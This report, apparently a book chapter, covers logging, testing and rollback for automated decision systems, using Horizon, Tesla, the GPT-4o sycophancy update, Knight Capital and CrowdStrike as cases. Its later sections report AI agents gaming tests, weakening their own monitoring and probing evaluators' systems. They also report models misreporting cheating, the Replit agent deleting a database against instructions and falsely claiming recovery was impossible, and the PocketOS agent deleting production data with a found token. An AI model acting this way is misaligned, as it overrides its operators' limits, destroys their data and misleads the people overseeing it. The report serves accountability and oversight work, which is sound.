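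Chakrabarti withdrew this amendment too, because the minister preferred to change the courts' procedural rules. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) show that its members worried about the "potentially severe consequences" of having to prove in every case that a computer worked. They approved draft rules for ministers to discuss with the peers. The drafts are meant to make lawyers comply with existing conditions on hearsay, including one that requires proof that the information a person supplied to a machine was accurate. The drafts therefore concern false inputs more than faulty software. The committee's next rules, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, made on 29 June, left the part on hearsay unchanged.

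England and Wales therefore still seem to have the presumption that applied to Horizon as 2026 ends. The draft rules will not remove it even if they take effect.

### Tesla's crash data

The defendants in the Horizon cases had trouble getting records from the organisation that was prosecuting them. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, an American civil case, the records belonged to the company the victims were suing.

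In April 2019 a Tesla Model S drove through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system switched on. The driver had dropped his phone and was reaching for it. The car hit a parked vehicle with two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

Within minutes of the crash, the car sent a "collision snapshot", with video and data from its sensors and controls, to Tesla's servers and then deleted its own copy. The Washington Post reported in August 2025 that police and the victims' lawyers spent years trying to get this information, while Tesla said it didn't have it. The lawyers eventually hired a hacker who specialised in Tesla's systems. He recovered data from the car's Autopilot computer, including traces of the upload. Tesla then found the file on its servers. The company denied hiding it and blamed mistakes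 in its handling of the data.

On 1 August 2025 a federal jury in Miami held Tesla one-third responsible for the crash and ordered it to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. The verdict concerned a defective product and inadequate warnings, not how companies should keep logs. Tesla said it would appeal. In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial.

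The car's logging worked well, and the record survived. But the victims could use it only because deleted data had left traces on a computer the police had kept. If the crash had destroyed that computer, the victims would probably have had to accept Tesla's statement that there was nothing to find. If the car had also sent a hash of the snapshot to a regulator, Tesla would still have held the only full copy, but the hash would have been evidence that it existed.

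### Logging duties in the EU

The European Union's AI Act makes logging compulsory for AI systems that it classes as high-risk, such as those that help decide who gets a job, a loan or public benefits. Three of its articles divide up the work:

- Article 12 requires that the system can record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The events must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor how it works.
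- Article 19 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to keep the logs under its control for a suitable period of at least six months.
- Article 26 puts a similar duty on deployers, the organisations that use the system, for the logs under their control. Other laws, particularly on data protection, can change the period in both cases.

Article 12 describes only in general terms what logs must contain, except for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Logs for those systems must record when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and who checked the result. An agency could comply with the general duty and still not record the legal authority for a decision or what happened to the person afterwards.

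The articles also don't require tamper-evident logs. Authorities can demand the logs from a provider, but Articles 12, 19 and 26 give no such right to the person the decision affected. Six months is also a short time to keep logs. The unlawful Australian cancellations continued for more than two years before the government paused them, and it took Misra more than ten years to clear her name. If a claimant learned of a fault after a year, the agency might already have lawfully deleted the evidence.

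The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that came into force in July postponed them, as *The National Law Review* explained in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses the act lists, such as recruitment and benefits, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products, such as machinery, that other EU safety laws cover. Until then, whether a high-risk system keeps a usable log depends on other laws and on the organisations themselves.

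### Recording people's choices

A log of one program's inputs and outputs starts too late to explain many mistakes. In *Decision Provenance*, Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2019) propose recording how data travel through a chain of systems, from the source to the decision and its consequences. In the Child Benefit case, HMRC's own log would show only that a travel record matched a claimant. A provenance record could also show that the match came from details a passenger had given before the journey, with nothing to confirm that she had boarded. Tracing the data forward would help HMRC find everyone else whose payments depended on the same kind of record.

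That would still leave out the people who decided to use the travel data. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, start from judicial review, in which courts examine how officials reached a decision and whether they had the power to make it. They want organisations to keep records from commissioning a system, through its development and use, to any later investigation. The records would include why the organisation wanted the system, what it thought the risks were and how it responded to complaints. In the Australian case, the policy team and the lawyers each thought the other understood the amendment. If they had been required to write down what they had checked, the gap might have been obvious.

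Ojewale and colleagues turn similar ideas into a working design for language models. Small pieces of software called emitters send a record to a shared log whenever something important happens, such as the end of a training run, a test, a new release or a change to the model's instructions. People add approvals, waivers of normal safeguards, and formal statements, for example that a dataset's licence permits its use, to the same log. Each of these entries must name the person responsible and give a reason, and it can set limits, such as an end date for a waiver.

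Ojewale and colleagues' main example is a bank whose AI assistant recommends an unsuitable mortgage. With the proposed log, investigators could search entries from the days around the complaint to find which model and instructions were running, which customers had access, and who had approved the release and on what conditions. They would still have to interview staff to find out why the advice was bad. Ojewale and colleagues say that a sequence of events doesn't establish what caused what.

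Such a log would have been useful at HMRC when staff at the workshop removed the payroll check. Recording that decision as a waiver would have required a named owner and a reason, and a rule could have blocked the rollout until someone senior approved it. The design allows for such rules, for instance that no system goes into service without a matching approval. However, the software will accept an uninformative reason such as "approved as discussed".

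The demonstration version, a small Python library, also shows that a log's reliability depends heavily on where an organisation keeps it. The library writes entries to a file and links them in a hash chain, which a checking program recomputes to detect changes in the middle of the file. But if someone deletes the last 50 entries, the remaining ones still form a valid chain, and someone who controls the file can also rewrite everything from the beginning. The full design addresses this by signing entries and registering their hashes with an outside service.

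The emitters are another weakness because they run as part of the software they record, so anyone who can change that software can switch them off. AI agents that write code and run commands may be able to do this themselves. According to ABC News, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its agents had weakened the company's monitoring of them. Neither a system nor the people whose work its log covers should be able to control that log.

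Log entries should go straight to a separate machine with different administrators, and the system being recorded should have permission to add entries but not to change or delete them. Where possible, a component that the system can't alter, such as the gateway all its commands must pass through, should do the recording. The separate machine should also raise an alarm if entries stop arriving, because otherwise a system that has switched off its logging looks the same as an idle one.

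## Tests and validation records: what a pass shows

A complete log can show that a program cancelled a payment, but not whether it should have. Judging that requires comparing what the program did with what it should have done. Organisations usually make this comparison by testing a program before release, and later offer the results as evidence that its decisions are sound.

A test consists of an input, an expected result and a comparison. To test the Australian payment software, an engineer could invent a job seeker who missed an appointment without a reasonable excuse, write down what should happen to her payment, run the program and check whether the program's result matches. A computer can make the comparison, but the expected result has to come from another source, and the choice of source can decide whether the program passes.

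| Source of the expected result | Expected result | What the program did | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The department's business rules | Cancel the payment | Cancelled it | Pass |
| The law after April 2022 | Consider the person's circumstances before cancelling | Cancelled it | Fail |

Engineers distinguish between verification and validation. Verification is checking that a program meets its specification, the written statement of how it should behave. Validation is checking that it is fit for its actual use. Comparing the Australian software with the business rules is verification, and comparing it with the law is part of validation.

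Even a sensible specification can leave out what people most want from a program. Software that looks for tumours in scans might agree with radiologists in nearly every test and still not help patients, perhaps because doctors ignore it. Regulators had cleared 1,357 AI medical devices, but researchers had tested only three on patient outcomes, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026).

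### Three thousand passes

Even if the expected results are right and the program passes every test, it may make mistakes that the tests happened to miss. A limit on how many can be calculated with simple mathematics.

If a program gets a fraction p of cases wrong, its chance of passing one randomly chosen test is 1 − p, and its chance of passing n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians commonly rule out any error rate that would produce a perfect record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they can't rule out is the solution of:

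(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If a system passes n tests with no failures, the upper limit on its error rate, with 95% confidence, is about 3/n. This limit is the error rate p at which the probability of passing n independent tests, (1 − p)ⁿ, is 0.05. When p is small, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−pn), and e^(−3) is about 0.05, so p is about 3/n.

If a program passes 3,000 tests without a failure, the upper limit on its error rate is about 1 in 1,000, at 95% confidence. A program that gets one case in 1,000 wrong has about a 5% chance of passing all 3,000 tests, and it will make about 1,000 mistakes in a million decisions. The tested program may be much better than that, or even perfect, but 3,000 passes can't establish it. Lowering the limit to 1 in 100,000 would take 300,000 tests without a failure.

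The calculation applies only if the tests are independent and represent the cases that the program will handle. Engineers usually pick typical cases and any awkward ones they can think of instead, which is a good way to find faults but not to estimate how often the program fails. Three thousand copies of one case with different names provide about as much evidence as a single test. HMRC's Child Benefit pilot was also unrepresentative, because it covered a much shorter period of travel than the full rollout.

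An average can also hide a group that the program treats badly. If 1% of claimants have recently been in hospital, a random sample of 3,000 cases will include about 30 of them. Even if all 30 pass, the error rate for that group could still be as high as about 10%, which is 100 times the limit for claimants in general.

Fixing a fault creates a new program, so the count of passed tests should start again from zero. The same applies to any other change to the running system, so a test report needs to identify the exact version tested.

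### Failures too rare to test for

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) consider systems such as aircraft controls, where the requirement may be a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. That is an average of one failure every 10 billion hours. Engineers who tested one copy of the system would expect to wait 1.14 million years for its first failure, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

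The 3/n limit applies to hours as well as cases. To show that a system fails less than once in 100 million hours, engineers would have to run it for about 300 million hours, or roughly 34,000 years, without a failure.

Butler and Finelli of NASA examined two ways around this. One is to track how quickly a program improves as engineers remove its bugs, then project the trend forward. In an earlier experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on fewer than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would need to remove 23 bugs to meet the aircraft requirement. But by then failures would be so rare that finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years.

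The other approach is to have separate teams write the same program and use the output that most versions agree on. Suppose each of three versions fails once in a million runs. If they fail independently, at least two will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But people tend to find the same parts of a problem difficult. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of one program each ran on a million inputs, and they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli point out that testing can't settle whether more reliable versions fail independently, because joint failures could be common enough to matter and still not appear in 100 years of testing.

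Their conclusion concerns extreme requirements. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood similarly argues that the reliability anyone can claim on scientific grounds is "relatively modest", which still allows useful claims about ordinary systems. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that reliability can be measured in at least one meaningful case, and that people who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

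Software that decides benefit claims is much easier to test than aircraft controls, because it needs to be right about each case, not to run for billions of hours. A computer can process thousands of old cases in minutes, but working out the right answers is slow. If a specialist needs half an hour for each case, 3,000 cases will take 1,500 hours. Butler and Finelli make a similar point about real-time systems, where checking an answer often takes much longer than producing it.

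### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, after mostly good test results. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, or too eager to please. The model flattered people and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how this happened. According to an earlier OpenAI statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

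OpenAI trains its models partly by rating the answers they write and adjusting the models to make highly rated answers more likely. The ratings combine several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. For this update, the company added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and made changes involving memory and more recent information. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

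Before release, the new model generally did well in automated tests of its abilities and behaviour. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the model to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of people using the old one. Those who tried the new model seemed to like it. Experienced staff also talked to the model at length, and some said its behaviour felt slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style, though, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. The release process had no test for sycophancy, even though OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time and its published rules for the model discouraged it.

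OpenAI had to decide whether a few experts' impressions should outweigh good results. It released the update, and later called this "the wrong call".

The favourable user trial was weaker evidence than it looked. OpenAI's trials measure, among other things, how often people press the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and the company had just trained the model on the same kind of feedback. A model that had learned to flatter people would probably do well on that measure. The trial could show that users liked the answers, but not whether the answers were good or merely pleasing.

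The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday something was clearly wrong. Late that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI announced several changes to its process:

- Problems with personality, reliability, deception or made-up facts can now block a release, even if the user trials look good.
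- The release process will include tests for sycophancy.
- Expert testers' impressions will count for more in the final decision.
- Some updates will have an early trial for users who volunteer to give feedback.
- OpenAI will announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

A sycophancy test should help catch the same fault again. OpenAI's promise to act on experts' impressions is potentially more valuable, because it covers faults that nobody has thought to test for. But outsiders can't check it as easily, since only OpenAI knows what its testers said and how much weight it gave their views. Better tests also don't produce a better model by themselves. Experts who spoke to Fortune (2025) saw no easy fix, and one said fully dealing with sycophancy would require more substantial changes to how companies develop and train models.

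### Agreeing the tests in advance

OpenAI decided how to respond to its mixed results after seeing them, when an update was ready to release. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a procedure for medical AI that moves this decision earlier. In a predetermined change control plan, a manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make to a device and how it will test them, and the FDA reviews the plan before the manufacturer makes any of the changes.

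Normally, a manufacturer that makes a significant change to a device on the market has to apply to the FDA again. This suits AI badly, because developers want to retrain their models as new data arrive. Congress gave the plans a legal basis in 2022, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains. The current guidance, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August 2025 and recommends that a plan contain:

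- a description of the planned modifications;
- a protocol for developing, testing and introducing them;
- an assessment of their impact.

The protocol is the most important part for anyone who later wants to know whether an update was justified. The December 2024 version of the FDA's guidance divides it into data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures, which the manufacturer remains responsible for carrying out. According to Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, the guidance also covers the manufacturer's labelling and quality control duties, and when a change still needs a new application. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* points out that a plan doesn't allow a device to learn without supervision or acquire new medical uses.

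Fibresolve, a device that helps diagnose the lung-scarring disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, has gone through the process. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes the conditions for updating it. The new version had to meet the original's targets for sensitivity (the share of people with the disease whom it identifies) and specificity (the share of people without it whom it clears). The developers kept a locked set of test data and ensured that no patient appeared in both the training and test data, so the model couldn't do well just by memorizing patients. They also had to confirm that the new version was no worse than the old one for particular groups of patients, which would expose some problems that averages hide.

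Fixing the pass mark beforehand makes it much harder to explain away a bad result, and a regulator with no stake in the release must also approve the tests. But a plan contains only the tests that somebody thought of. If OpenAI had written one for GPT-4o in 2024, it might well have had no test for sycophancy.

Few manufacturers have plans so far. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues found plans for 43 of 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. Only 72% of the plans reported all four elements the researchers looked for: the list of changes, the protocol, the impact assessment and how the manufacturer would notify users. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a higher rate for 2024 alone, 28 of 168 devices, but evidently counts a narrower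 set of devices. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* includes guidance on such plans for medical devices in general among the documents to finalise that year.

The EU's AI Act contains a similar idea. A substantial change to a high-risk system normally requires a new assessment, unless the provider defined the change in advance and documented it during the first assessment. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the act doesn't specify how detailed this description must be. A vague description could allow a provider to make almost any change without a new assessment.

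### Programs that game their tests

Suppose an agency asks an AI agent to repair a program that calculates repayments and to keep working until three tests pass. The tests expect £120, £45 and £0 for three claimants. The agent could fix the calculation, write code that recognises those three claimants and returns the expected amounts, or edit the tests. In each case, the test report would show three passes.

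Researchers call this reward hacking, or cheating, without necessarily implying an intention to deceive. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a measure of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan put 20 models through 25 scenarios and averaged the share of runs in which they cheated. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, 62.8%, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one run, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

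The gap between the best and worst models is far too large to be due to chance, but the order of models with similar scores is less certain. Faisal reports a rate of 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. The rates also depend on which scenarios Gray Swan chose, so an agency can't assume that an agent will cheat equally often in the agency's own work. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but also sells private tests to AI developers.

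The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model it examined in a set of cybersecurity tests tried to cheat. The models had to find a hidden code by breaking into a simulated computer system, within stated rules. Some searched the internet for solutions or attacked the software that ran the test. Rates of attempted cheating ranged from 7.8% to 14.1% (67 of 475 runs), according to a Chinese news report by 茄子 (2026), *最新安全评估报告*. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a test that was impossible to solve because the institute had set it up wrongly. The model being tested wrote code, ran it on an outside service and tried to get into AISI's own systems from there, which set off a security alert.

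Asking the model what it did is an unreliable check. AISI found that models didn't consistently admit to attempted cheating, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either. AISI has people read its test records before it publishes results, but expects this to become harder as models improve. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants loopholes in the tasks so that software can detect when an agent uses one. This measures an agent's tendency to cheat more reliably than human inspection, though it can't rule out cheating through a loophole that nobody planted.

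Telling agents that only the tests matter seems to be a bad idea. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested six leading models. When agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's attempt, 34% of agents still cheated.

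A sensible precaution is to keep some tests where the agent can't read or change them. The 3/n limit applies only if the tests represent cases the agent hasn't seen, and tests it has seen no longer do. If the agent passes 300 hidden, randomly chosen cases, the limit on its error rate is about 1%, but the same number of passes on visible tests may be almost no evidence of how it will handle the next claimant.

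Hidden tests don't help if the expected results are wrong, which is a particular danger when the same AI writes both the program and its tests. Even without cheating, a model that has learned the Australian law as it stood before 2022 may write code that cancels the payment automatically and a test that expects automatic cancellation, so the code will pass. Such tests can still catch slips, such as a misplaced minus sign, but they are poor evidence that the model understood the job. Knight and Leveson's programmers made related mistakes even though they worked separately, and there is less reason to expect independent mistakes when one model does both tasks. Using a different model for the tests may help somewhat. It would be safer to have someone who knows the law work out the expected results for a sample of cases without seeing the code.

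### Checking the result instead of the program

Another approach, from work on elections, is to check the outcome without relying on the software. In 2006 the cryptographer Ronald Rivest and John Wack of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology proposed a requirement for voting systems that they called software independence. A system meets it if no undetected fault in its software can cause an undetectable change in the election result. The software may contain bugs or even a backdoor, as long as people can discover that the result is wrong.

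Scanners can quickly count paper ballots that voters have checked on election night, and officials can later compare a random sample of those ballots with what the scanners recorded. The statistician Philip Stark developed a method for deciding how many ballots to examine, called a risk-limiting audit. If the reported winner actually lost, the audit has at most a chosen chance, say 5%, of failing to correct the result.

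Suppose scanners counted 100,000 ballots and reported 52,000 votes for Ahmed and 48,000 for Brown. Ahmed's lead is 4,000 votes. Misreading one Brown ballot as a vote for Ahmed changes the lead by two, because it takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other. If Ahmed didn't really win, the scanners must have misread at least 2,000 ballots, or 2% of the total.

Officials draw ballots at random and compare each one with the scanner's record of that same ballot. If at least 2% of the records are wrong, the chance that n ballots all match is at most 0.98ⁿ. This falls below 5% at n = 149:

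0.98¹⁴⁹ ≈ 0.049

So 149 matching ballots are enough to confirm the result of a 100,000-vote election at a 5% risk limit. The 3/n rule gives almost the same answer, since 3/0.02 = 150. If the officials find mismatches, they have to examine more ballots, and they may end up counting all of them by hand. The hand count then replaces the scanners' result. (The formulas in practical use are a little more complicated, so that a few harmless mismatches don't force a full count.)

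The sample size depends mainly on the margin. Officials would also need to sample 149 ballots in an election with a million ballots and the same percentages, but they would need about 1,500 if Ahmed had led by only 400 votes out of 100,000.

The method relies on the paper ballots being complete and correct. Officials have to keep them secure and account for all of them, because an audit can't detect that someone replaced a box before the audit began. If a machine prints the ballots, voters have to read the printout, since otherwise the machine's mistakes may remain on the paper.

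It also matters whether officials believe the computer or the physical record when the two disagree. Subpostmasters' cash counts were a physical check on Horizon, but the Post Office generally believed the computer. In a risk-limiting audit, election officials accept the paper ballots over the computer's count.

A benefits agency could use part of this method by randomly selecting cancelled payments and asking experienced officials to decide each case again. The officials would use the original documents and the current law, without seeing the software's decision. Unlike a test written from the business rules, this review could have exposed the Australian fault. It would be slower than comparing ballots, and officials might reasonably disagree about some cases.

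The sample size wouldn't carry over, however. An election audit only has to establish who won, so a few hundred misread ballots don't matter if the lead is 4,000 votes. But each claimant needs the right decision about her own payment. If 149 reviewed decisions were all correct, the agency could still be getting up to 2% wrong, or 20,000 people in a million decisions.

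## Restoring earlier versions of software and data

When new software makes wrong decisions, the quickest remedy is often to restore the previous version, as OpenAI did when it withdrew its GPT-4o update. Rolling back is harder when the software has also changed records or sent instructions to other systems.

Suppose a benefits agency installs a new version of its payment software on Monday, and on Wednesday staff notice that it is cancelling the wrong people's payments. A careful rollback would go like this:

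1. **Detect the fault.** Someone has to see the wrong cancellations and suspect Monday's release.
2. **Stop further action.** The agency switches off automatic cancellations, even though nobody knows the cause yet.
3. **Preserve evidence.** Engineers copy the program, its settings, the logs and the database as they stand.
4. **Choose a known good version.** Friday's version may do, if records show that it handled these cases correctly.
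5. **Restore it** on every machine.
6. **Check it.** Engineers confirm which version each machine is running and try it on some of the cases that went wrong.
7. **Deal with data written since.** Between Monday and Wednesday, claimants reported new jobs and addresses. Restoring Friday's database would erase these along with the wrong cancellations, so staff must either correct Wednesday's database or re-enter the good data into Friday's.

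None of this recalls a letter or pays anyone the money they missed, which takes new actions outside the software.

### Staged releases and converted data

Engineers can limit the damage from a faulty version by releasing it in stages. They first install it on a few machines, called a canary, and watch for trouble before moving on to larger groups. If something goes wrong, they only have to restore the machines that already have the new version.

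Rarer faults require a larger canary group to detect. By the 3/n rule, engineers would need about 3,000 machines to be 95% sure of seeing a fault that affects one in 1,000. They would need only a few machines to see a fault that crashes nearly every one.

Old code may also fail on data that the new version has converted. For example, if Friday's program stores payments in pounds and Monday's version converts them to pence, £120.50 becomes 12,050. If engineers then restore only Friday's program, it will read that number as £12,050. A program that looks for a field that no longer exists will probably stop, which is inconvenient but safer than continuing with wrong amounts.

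Neon, a database company, warns that reverting an app's code without its database can cause broken queries and mismatched data. Neon has an interest in saying this because it sells database snapshots, but the problem is real. Restoring the code and database together avoids it but loses newer data. Engineers can also have the new version store data in both the old and new formats, and delete the old format only when they are sure they won't need to go back.

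### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 a software fault cost Knight Capital more than $460 million, and an attempted rollback made the problem worse. Knight was a broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, investigated, and its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) details the findings. Knight settled without admitting or denying them.

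Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop sending orders once it had traded enough shares. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the router and didn't test Power Peg again. After that, Power Peg would keep sending orders if anything switched it on.

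In July 2012 Knight prepared new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August. The code was supposed to replace Power Peg and reused its flag, a marker that could be set to "yes" on an order. Setting the flag to "yes" would switch on the new function if the new code was installed, but would still switch on Power Peg if the old code was in place.

Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. No second person checked the installation, and no written procedure required a check. Comparing hashes of the program on each server would have exposed the difference. The staged release didn't reveal the mistake, apparently because the relevant code ran only for orders carrying the flag, and there were none until the exchange's programme began.

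On 1 August seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, while the eighth ran Power Peg. Knight's technology staff looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers, which was a reasonable guess because the trouble had started the day that code came into use. But customers' orders still carried the flag, which made the old code on those servers run Power Peg too. The SEC found that the removal "worsened the problem". The staff had made the same kind of mistake as in the pounds-and-pence example, restoring the old code while its input kept the new meaning.

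In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced 4 million trades in more than 397 million shares. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and had mistakenly sold about $3.15 billion of shares. It eventually lost roughly $10 million for each minute of trading.

Knight had an earlier chance to act. Between about 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, its systems automatically sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

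It also had no instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Disconnecting the router would have stopped the orders without anyone having to work out which code was to blame, and it would have left all eight servers unchanged for investigators.

### CrowdStrike

CrowdStrike sells security software that monitors customers' computers for signs of attack. One part, which the company calls a sensor, runs in the core of Windows, where a fault can crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike released new versions of the sensor in stages but, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), didn't do so for the small files of detection rules it sent out between versions.

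CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how one of these files caused a worldwide outage on 19 July 2024. A new type of rule could refer to 21 items of data, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. The company's tests, and the first few files it sent out, accepted any value for the 21st, so the sensor never read it. The file of 19 July required a particular value, so the sensor looked for a 21st item in a list of 20, read memory beyond the end of the list and crashed Windows. A separate program that checked the files before release had passed this one because it was also designed for 21 items.

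The dates below come from the root-cause report, the preliminary review and CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024).

| Date (2024) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 July, 04:09 UTC | CrowdStrike releases the faulty file |
| 19 July, 05:27 UTC | It replaces the file with a good version, 78 minutes later |
| 22 July | It introduces automated ways to repair crashed machines |
| 24 July | More than 97% of Windows sensors are online, compared with before the release |
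| 29 July | About 99% are online |
| 6 August | It publishes its root-cause report |
| 9 August | Its deadline for a corrected sensor to be generally available |

CrowdStrike's side of the rollback took 78 minutes. This protected computers that were switched off or disconnected at the time, but the faulty file affected 8.5 million Windows devices, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content Update Caused Global Outage*. These devices had to stay online long enough to download a correction, but many kept crashing when they restarted.

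CrowdStrike told customers to restart affected machines, preferably with a network cable attached, because a wired connection starts faster than Wi-Fi and might let the good file arrive before the machine crashed again. If that failed, someone had to repair each machine individually, for instance by deleting the faulty file by hand. Machines with encrypted disks could also require a recovery key. The 99% figure doesn't show how many machines were still down on 29 July, because the number online normally varies by about 1% from week to week.

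Customers who rented machines in the cloud could also attach the disk to a working machine and delete the bad file, or restore the whole disk from a snapshot taken before 04:09. Restoring a snapshot is simpler, but it also discards everything the machine saved after that snapshot.

A staged release would probably have prevented most of this, since the fault was severe enough to show up in a small canary group. CrowdStrike now releases its rule files in stages too, and can roll them back at each stage. It also lets customers choose when and where to install them.

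### Replit: a false report that the data were gone

At Knight and CrowdStrike, engineers had to replace faulty software. In two more recent cases, AI agents deleted live data, and the owners had to find out whether a copy survived.

Replit lets people build software by describing what they want to an AI agent. In July 2025, the agent deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software businesses. Lemkin had been using Replit for nine days. By SaaStr's count, the database held records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. Lemkin had repeatedly told the agent not to change anything, but it had direct access to the database, so nothing enforced the instruction.

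When Lemkin asked about recovery, the agent falsely replied that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. In a post reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin wrote that "the rollback did work". Replit's documentation, quoted by The Stack, stated that a rollback included database changes. Replit had announced a feature called "time travel" two months earlier, in *May 16, 2025* (2025).

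According to SaaStr, the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups. It may have produced a plausible answer without any information to base it on. Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that he now knew he should have challenged it. Neon, which supplied Replit's databases, typically kept their history for only up to seven days. If Lemkin had believed the agent and come back two weeks later, he might no longer have been able to restore the data.

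CPO Magazine's *Replit AI Meltdown Trashes Vibe Coding Project Amid Data Wipe* reported that the agent had "irrevocably" deleted all of Lemkin's work, but his own posts contradict this. The data clearly came back, but it is less clear who did what to restore them. Fortune reported that Lemkin recovered the data manually, while a Fast Company article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit.

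Replit responded by separating the databases its agent uses for development from those that hold live data. Ordinary rollbacks now restore the database only if the user chooses to include it, and restoring a live database is a separate procedure.

### PocketOS: backups deleted with the original

PocketOS makes software that businesses use to manage bookings. In April 2026 it was using an AI agent in Cursor, a programming tool, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent found an access token, which works like a password, and used it to delete the storage volume that held PocketOS's live database. PocketOS's founder, Crane, who posts as lifeof_jer, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that one command had deleted the database and all the volume's backups in nine seconds.

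Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, the company that hosted the database, explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo the deletion. But the agent sent its command directly to Railway's servers by an older route, which deleted the volume at once. The token also gave access to everything in the account, far more than the agent needed.

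The two accounts differ about the backups. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion only made them "look unavailable", and that Railway also keeps copies elsewhere in case of disasters such as a data centre fire. Crane had good reason to think they were gone, since Railway's *Backups* includes the warning "Wiping a volume deletes all backups". According to Tom's Hardware, Railway had first indicated that it couldn't recover the data.

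Railway recovered them two days later, and Abdelwahab says that PocketOS got everything back. Crane confirmed the recovery on 27 April. Abdelwahab doesn't say which copy Railway used, so the case is weak evidence that the ordinary backups would have been enough.

Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that PocketOS worked from a three-month-old backup in the meantime. Crane spent a day helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation e-mails. When the company got the original data back, it presumably had to merge them with whatever people had entered during those two days.

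Railway now delays all volume deletions for 48 hours, including those sent directly to its servers, and also delays deleting the backups. This protects customers who lose a whole volume, but not those who lose only the data inside it. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* (docrocket-mad), a customer describes running a command that erased a database's contents. Someone replied on Railway's forum that Railway could do nothing without backups.

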